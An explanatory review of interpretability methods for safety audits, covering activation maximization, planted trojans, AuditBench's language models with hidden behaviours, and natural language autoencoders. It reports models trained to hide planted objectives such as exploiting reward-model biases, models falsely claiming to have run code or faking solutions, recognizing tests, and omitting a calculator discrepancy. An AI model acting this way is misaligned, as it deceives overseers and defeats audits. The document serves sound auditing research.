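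Latent training may therefore make refusal easier to describe, while the type of training Elimadi used appears to make it harder. The studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things in different models. But fewer active features on a naming task don't necessarily mean that every behaviour has become simpler. A concentrated representation can also help an attacker, since the direction from the model with latent training was the most effective at removing refusals from all three models. Abbas and colleagues did not look for circuits or train SAEs.

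### The cost at larger scale

Attacking vectors takes less computation than attacking text, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that a ten-step attack still made training about ten times slower. They tested models with two to seven billion parameters, reduced the precision of the weights, and trained small added matrices instead of the full network. They lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion parameters or more. Elimadi updated every weight, but in a model more than 500 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model.

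A one-step attack would save most of the computation. It gave similar robustness when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned models, with a slightly worse trade-off against usefulness, but it failed badly when Elimadi trained from scratch. Training against stronger attacks also tends to make models less capable. Some of the fine-tuned models learned to refuse requests phrased a certain way. The R2D2 model, for example, refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite version, and it also answered a polite request to explain how to build a bomb.

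Training directly for small circuits is also hard to scale. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero. This produced circuits that people could understand but made the models less capable, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Wu and colleagues tested sparse training and found no strong evidence that it led models to use one circuit for all templates.

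None of these studies searched for text that maximizes the activation of a component in a robust language model, so it is unknown whether adversarial training improves activation maximization for text as it does for images. The benefit could be smaller for text, since searches over real tokens can't make tiny changes and often return partly readable text already. A researcher could test this by running the same search on Elimadi's two models and asking people to predict, from the resulting prompts, which new passages activate each component.

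## What can a safety audit learn from a large model that is not robust?

A safety audit of a model's internals examines its activations and weights for dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing could miss. When the model is not robust, activation maximization can suggest what a component detects, but an auditor learns very little from a search that fails. The auditor can easily make the mistake of dismissing a component as meaningless because its visualization is noise, or of clearing a model because the search found no worrying input, when the search had only stopped at an unrelated adversarial one. In experiments with planted faults, such searches often missed the fault.

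### One component, two errors

In a hypothetical audit, a network looks at photographs of luggage and decides which bags need a search. The auditor doesn't know that someone has tampered with the training data so that the network passes any bag with a green sticker, or that one hidden component detects the sticker. That component's activation stays below 1 for ordinary bags and reaches 4 for a bag with the sticker, and any activation above 3 makes the network pass the bag.

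Suppose the component responds roughly linearly to two patterns at right angles to each other, the sticker and a fragile high-frequency pattern. A change of length 1 towards the sticker raises the activation by 0.5, so adding the whole sticker, a change of length 8, raises it by 4. A change of length 1 along the high-frequency pattern raises the activation by 10. Gradient ascent divides each step between the two patterns in proportion to these rates. After it has moved the image a distance of 8, the activation has risen by about 80, but the auditor sees static because the sticker has only 5% of its full strength.

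An intervention can show that the component matters even though nobody has found what triggers it, so the auditor shouldn't conclude that it detects nothing. If the auditor sets the component's activation to 4 while the network processes an ordinary bag, the network passes the bag. Switching the component off would have been less informative because it is already nearly inactive on ordinary bags.

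An auditor who skips this test might repeat the search from 100 random starts, get static every time, and report that no realistic image triggers the component. If one run in 1,000 ends at a recognizable sticker, 100 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. The search doesn't favour the sticker, because static produces an activation twenty times as high. Every run also reaches a high activation, so high activations don't show that the search was thorough.

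Other tools can miss the sticker too. An image constraint that suppresses static makes the sticker easier to find, unless it also suppresses the sticker's sharp edges. Dataset examples show the sticker only if the auditor's photographs include one. Otherwise, the top examples might be green suitcases, which would suggest a harmless colour detector. Even the true maximum would not show how the component responds to other images, which is why Geirhos and colleagues advise against using visualizations to confirm a conclusion.

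### Tests with planted faults in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger, such as the sticker, and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify the triggers. Because the researchers had chosen the triggers, they could tell whether an interpretation was right.

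Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as an elephant-skin texture that made it label repainted photographs "ice cream". The other four were real objects, such as a fork, which made it label photographs "cicada". Casper and colleagues altered about 1 in 3,000 training images for each patch or style and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 for each object. Accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

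The researchers tested nine tools, none of which needs examples of the trigger. Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the 10 that best met its objective. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the right triggers from eight options. Two versions of activation maximization used the Fourier method, and two others used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and tends to produce smooth images.

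| Tool | What it searches for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier, hidden neurons | Images that activate neurons linked to the target class | Among the worst |
| Fourier, class output | Images that activate the target class | Among the worst |
| CPPN, hidden neurons | As above, with smoother images | In between |
| CPPN, class output | As above, with smoother images | Among the best |
| TABOR | A small pattern that causes the error, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
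| Adversarial patch | A patch that causes the error on many images | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | A patch from an image generator that causes the error | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Real image patches that activate the network like such a generated patch | Among the best |

No single tool let people choose correctly more than half the time. If everyone who did not recognize the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that only about 43% of people had recognized it. None of the tools worked for the style trojans.

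Activation maximization was therefore among both the best and the worst tools, depending on how the search represented the image. Every test used the same network, so an auditor who used only the Fourier method could have declared a class safe when it had a working trojan. Visualizing hidden neurons was less useful than visualizing class outputs, even though the researchers had picked the ten neurons that most raised the target class's output when their activations were doubled. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually recognize a trigger together, and that visualizing them separately brings up many irrelevant patterns.

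A real audit would be harder than the benchmark in some ways. The researchers told each tool which class to investigate, people had only eight triggers to choose from, and trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. Tools that highlight important pixels had an even easier task, because they received images that already contained the trigger, yet many of the 16 that Casper and colleagues tried struggled to beat a simple edge detector. But the benchmark covers only 12 trojans and one kind of question, so a poor score doesn't prove that a tool is useless.

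### Hidden behaviours in language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for language models, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. They call the training against confession "adversarial training", but it does not use the perturbed inputs that make a model robust.

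An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the audited model to complete, raised the rate to 58.0%. A similar tool that generated users' messages reached 53.2%, and one that forced the start of the model's answer reached 51.6%.

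Tools that used the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Where that training was stronger, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. None of the 13 tool configurations used activation maximization.

Internal tools can still provide clues that chat alone often misses. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. In one set of 16 runs, chat alone revealed this once, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) 8 times, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, 14 times. But a clue doesn't help if the investigator fails to use it. When an agent investigated a model that faked solutions to programming problems, SAE features pointed to the format of programming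 tests, but the agent still asked only generic questions about coding.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow fine-tuning can leave a small, readable trace in a model's activations. Their main results also come from only one base model.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines some naturally occurring behaviours, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claiming to have run code when it cannot run any. The paper's test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, although a much larger search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger it. An auditor who relied on the smaller set would have wrongly cleared the model of it.

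Kane and colleagues instead trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating only part of a small set of added weights. They divided the resulting score by the score after updating all the added weights. When they updated 5% of these weights, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code. A behaviour that a model learns by changing so few weights may already be present. The ratio was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the larger search had not found.

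To use this method, the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a suspected behaviour and something to compare it with. The method can also miss a behaviour. When Kane and colleagues trained five models on five planted behaviours, none of the models learned laziness easily, not even the one that already had it. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Are interpretability and adversarial attacks inseparable?

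Several of the best tools in the trojan benchmark came from research on adversarial attacks. Casper has argued in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of posts, that the study of interpretability and the study of adversaries are inseparable. The case has four parts:

- Methods that make networks more robust tend to make them more interpretable, and the reverse. The clear visualizations that Engstrom and colleagues got from robust networks are a leading example.
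- Someone who understands a network should be able to design an attack on it, so attacks can test whether an interpretation is right.
- An attack that works reveals something about the network, especially if a person can recognize the pattern that caused the error.
- A deceptive model may misbehave only on inputs that nobody can produce during testing. Interpretability and attacks on hidden activations can both target the machinery behind the misbehaviour without that input.

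Casper also concludes that image classifiers use many patterns that people cannot recognize. If so, some noisy visualizations are accurate, and more effort will not turn them into familiar concepts.

One objection is that robustness and interpretability may go together only because both result from regularization, which discourages needlessly complex solutions. Another is that some adversarial examples are bugs, as Nakkiran showed, and reflect only chance features of one network's weights. Superposition could also make such bugs common. Casper doubts this because deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should have more superposition. A reader of the series objected that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, regardless of shape. Casper replied that a narrow layer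 must still hold more information per neuron than a wide layer that represents the same amount.

Later evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. Attacks are a good test of an interpretation, and forcing the start of a language model's answer is both a common attack and one of the best tools in AuditBench. But a robust model isn't always easier to understand. In GPT-2 Small, for example, adversarial training made circuits smaller only when the circuits had to reproduce the behaviour very closely.

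Casper advises building a toolbox rather than looking for one best tool, because each tool favours different kinds of explanation. In the main example, the trojan benchmark, people who saw images from all nine tools did best, but their lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant.

### What each option assumes and costs

An auditor who cannot rely on activation maximization has several alternatives.

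| Option | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to be robust | The robust model works like the original | Computation and accuracy, and the result is a different model |
| Describe the inputs with a separate robust model | Its features capture what causes the errors | Labelled data, and results that are only correlations |
| Look at dataset examples | The data contain the trigger | One pass through the data |
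| Intervene on a component | The auditor has a hypothesis, and the altered activations are realistic | New runs for every hypothesis |
| Translate activations into text | The text describes the activation truthfully | Training and running two more language models |

Retraining is the least suitable method for judging a model already in use. If adversarial training happened to remove the luggage network's response to stickers, an audit of the robust copy would find nothing wrong, but the original would still let marked bags through.

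Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, left the inspected model unchanged and used a robust ResNet-50 to describe its inputs. Their method, Barlow, works as follows:

1. Run a set of labelled photographs through the robust network and record the activations in the layer before the output.
2. Take all the photographs of one class, or all those that the inspected model assigned to it, and mark the ones that the model got wrong.
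3. Find the 20 robust features that carry the most information about these errors.
4. Train a small decision tree on those features to separate errors from correct answers.
5. Visualize each feature in the tree with dataset examples, heat maps and activation maximization.

A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purses in the ImageNet training set. The error rate was 41.8% for purses that only weakly activated a feature that seemed to detect buckles, and these purses accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the other purses. An engineer could respond by collecting more photographs of purses without buckles.

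In a study with 312 crowdworkers, most of the 1,200 visualizations were easy to describe. The workers chose heat maps as the most useful view in 43% of answers, activation maximization images in 18%, and both in 32%. Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners, who each examined two groups of errors. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and 10 could for both. But the practitioners were inspecting the robust network itself, so the interviews do not test how well its features explain a different model.

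Singla and colleagues acknowledge that when the inspected model is not robust, the features may describe the data rather than anything the model computes. The buckle result is a correlation, so the standard network might rely on something else that tends to appear with buckles. The method would probably miss errors caused by fragile patterns, and it would miss the green sticker unless some of the labelled photographs included one.

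Interventions can test a cause directly, but the result may still have more than one explanation. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's audit of that model, in which Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing that it was being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions. It may behave worse in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case the intervention removed a safeguard that would also work in real use.

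### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations that a language model has already produced, so they don't have to search for an input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R, which sees only the text, tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes

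E‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write texts that lead to better reconstructions. The reward does not require these texts to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on short texts in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guessed what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

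Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA texts mentioned Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka and well before the model replied in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

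In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output, supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the texts were causally connected to the model's behaviour. When the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the NLA text to a mouse and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

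Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognizes a test, so what the texts suggest about this is harder to check. The researchers instead changed conditions that should affect recognition. NLA texts mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in real use, and usually less often when the prompts were more realistic. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions. But in a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, so a low count doesn't show that the model is unaware.

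The closest test to a full audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA discovered the objective without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Relevant terms appeared even for generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", so a hidden behaviour can leave traces before an auditor finds its trigger. The choice of layer mattered, because an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the objective that connected them. The researchers warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a trojan.

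### Where the translations go wrong

NLA texts often contain false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

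In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that the text describes it correctly. A wrong name could still work as a label if the verbalizer always used it for the same activation.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The study replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a published NLA of a Qwen model with a false alternative. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but the result means that an NLA can score well by capturing the general subject of a text while getting the details wrong.

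In small artificial examples, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs, because paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But a paraphrase preserves a false claim, so their test may not detect this kind of code. Dingeto's remedy is to train the audited model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. Like adversarial training, this changes the model the auditor wanted to examine.

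NLAs need a lot of computation, which limits how widely auditors can use them. The reinforcement learning stage for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy of a model takes more resources than the audit itself. Auditors may be able to reuse an existing one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs still worked on lightly fine-tuned models, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. They detected broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning better than a method that used only the model's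 outputs, but not as well as the best methods for comparing two models.

Activation oracles have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vague answers among them. An oracle may also infer the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, so it is hard to tell whether the answer uses any information about the model's own processing. The paper's improved training made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

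### What developers say they use

Developers describe their audits in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes ranking SAE features by gradient-based estimates of their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic also used NLAs on both models, and they plan to use NLAs in future audits to check for unspoken test awareness.

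None of these tools relies on activation maximization. They start from activations that the model produces on real or specially written text. This avoids adversarial noise, but the results depend on the auditor choosing the right text. Anthropic presents the tools in the Opus 4.6 card as examples, so its researchers may have used activation maximization for other purposes.

A model's behaviour can also change its developer's assessment of risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
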